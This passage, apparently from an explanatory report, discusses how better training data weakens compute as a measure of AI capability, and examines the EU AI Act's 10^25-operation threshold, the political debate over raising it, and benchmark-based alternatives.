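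That second change partly involves data, because it means training smaller models on more text. But Gundlach and colleagues measured loss and left data quality to later work, so their results don't show how much data quality contributed. Epoch AI concludes that both explanations are probably important and neither fully accounts for the numbers.

A single multiplier is too crude to predict jumps. In the chemistry example, the better mixture might improve average scores as much as 5% more compute would, while raising the score on chemistry problems from chance to nearly perfect.

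### Compute thresholds in law

Regulators also use compute to predict what a model can do. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The United States had a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but *Beyond Training* (2026) lists it as revoked.

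Better data weakens the link between compute and ability. If the twelvefold gain from the small experiments held at this scale, a model trained with 10^24 operations on a 2025 corpus would match one trained with 1.2·10^25 on a 2019 corpus, yet only the second would exceed the EU threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same general point and recommends using compute mainly as an initial filter.

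The law covers part of this gap. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites a recital of the Act that counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data. A developer who uses compute to get better data therefore moves closer to the threshold. But selecting better pages from the web takes little compute compared with training, so it would hardly change the total.

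Most of the political debate has been about raising the threshold. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), about 30 public models had passed 10^25 operations by April 2025, but only two had passed 10^26. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update by April 2026. A higher threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would also exempt more models that owe their abilities to better data.

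The case for keeping compute as the measure regulators use is mostly practical. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that compute is objective and lets regulators act early. A developer can calculate it from the planned parameters and tokens before training starts. Data quality has no comparable unit, and which of two corpora ranks higher can depend on the test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) accepts that compute is an imperfect measure of risk but notes that models trained with more of it are generally more capable. The three PaLM models are an example, since all were trained on the same data but only the largest succeeded on 28 tasks.

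Regulators could instead measure capability directly. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the Commission's research centre, proposes combining many benchmarks into a general measure. This measure would reflect improvements from better data, but only once there is a trained model to test. Developers could also raise the score by training on the types of question it uses, and an average could hide a jump in one dangerous skill.

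The Act already allows a combination of these approaches. The Commission can classify a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, and it must consider criteria that include benchmark results and the quality or size of the training dataset. To use that power before the model is released, the Commission would need to learn about an unusual change in the data or a sudden rise in scores during training.
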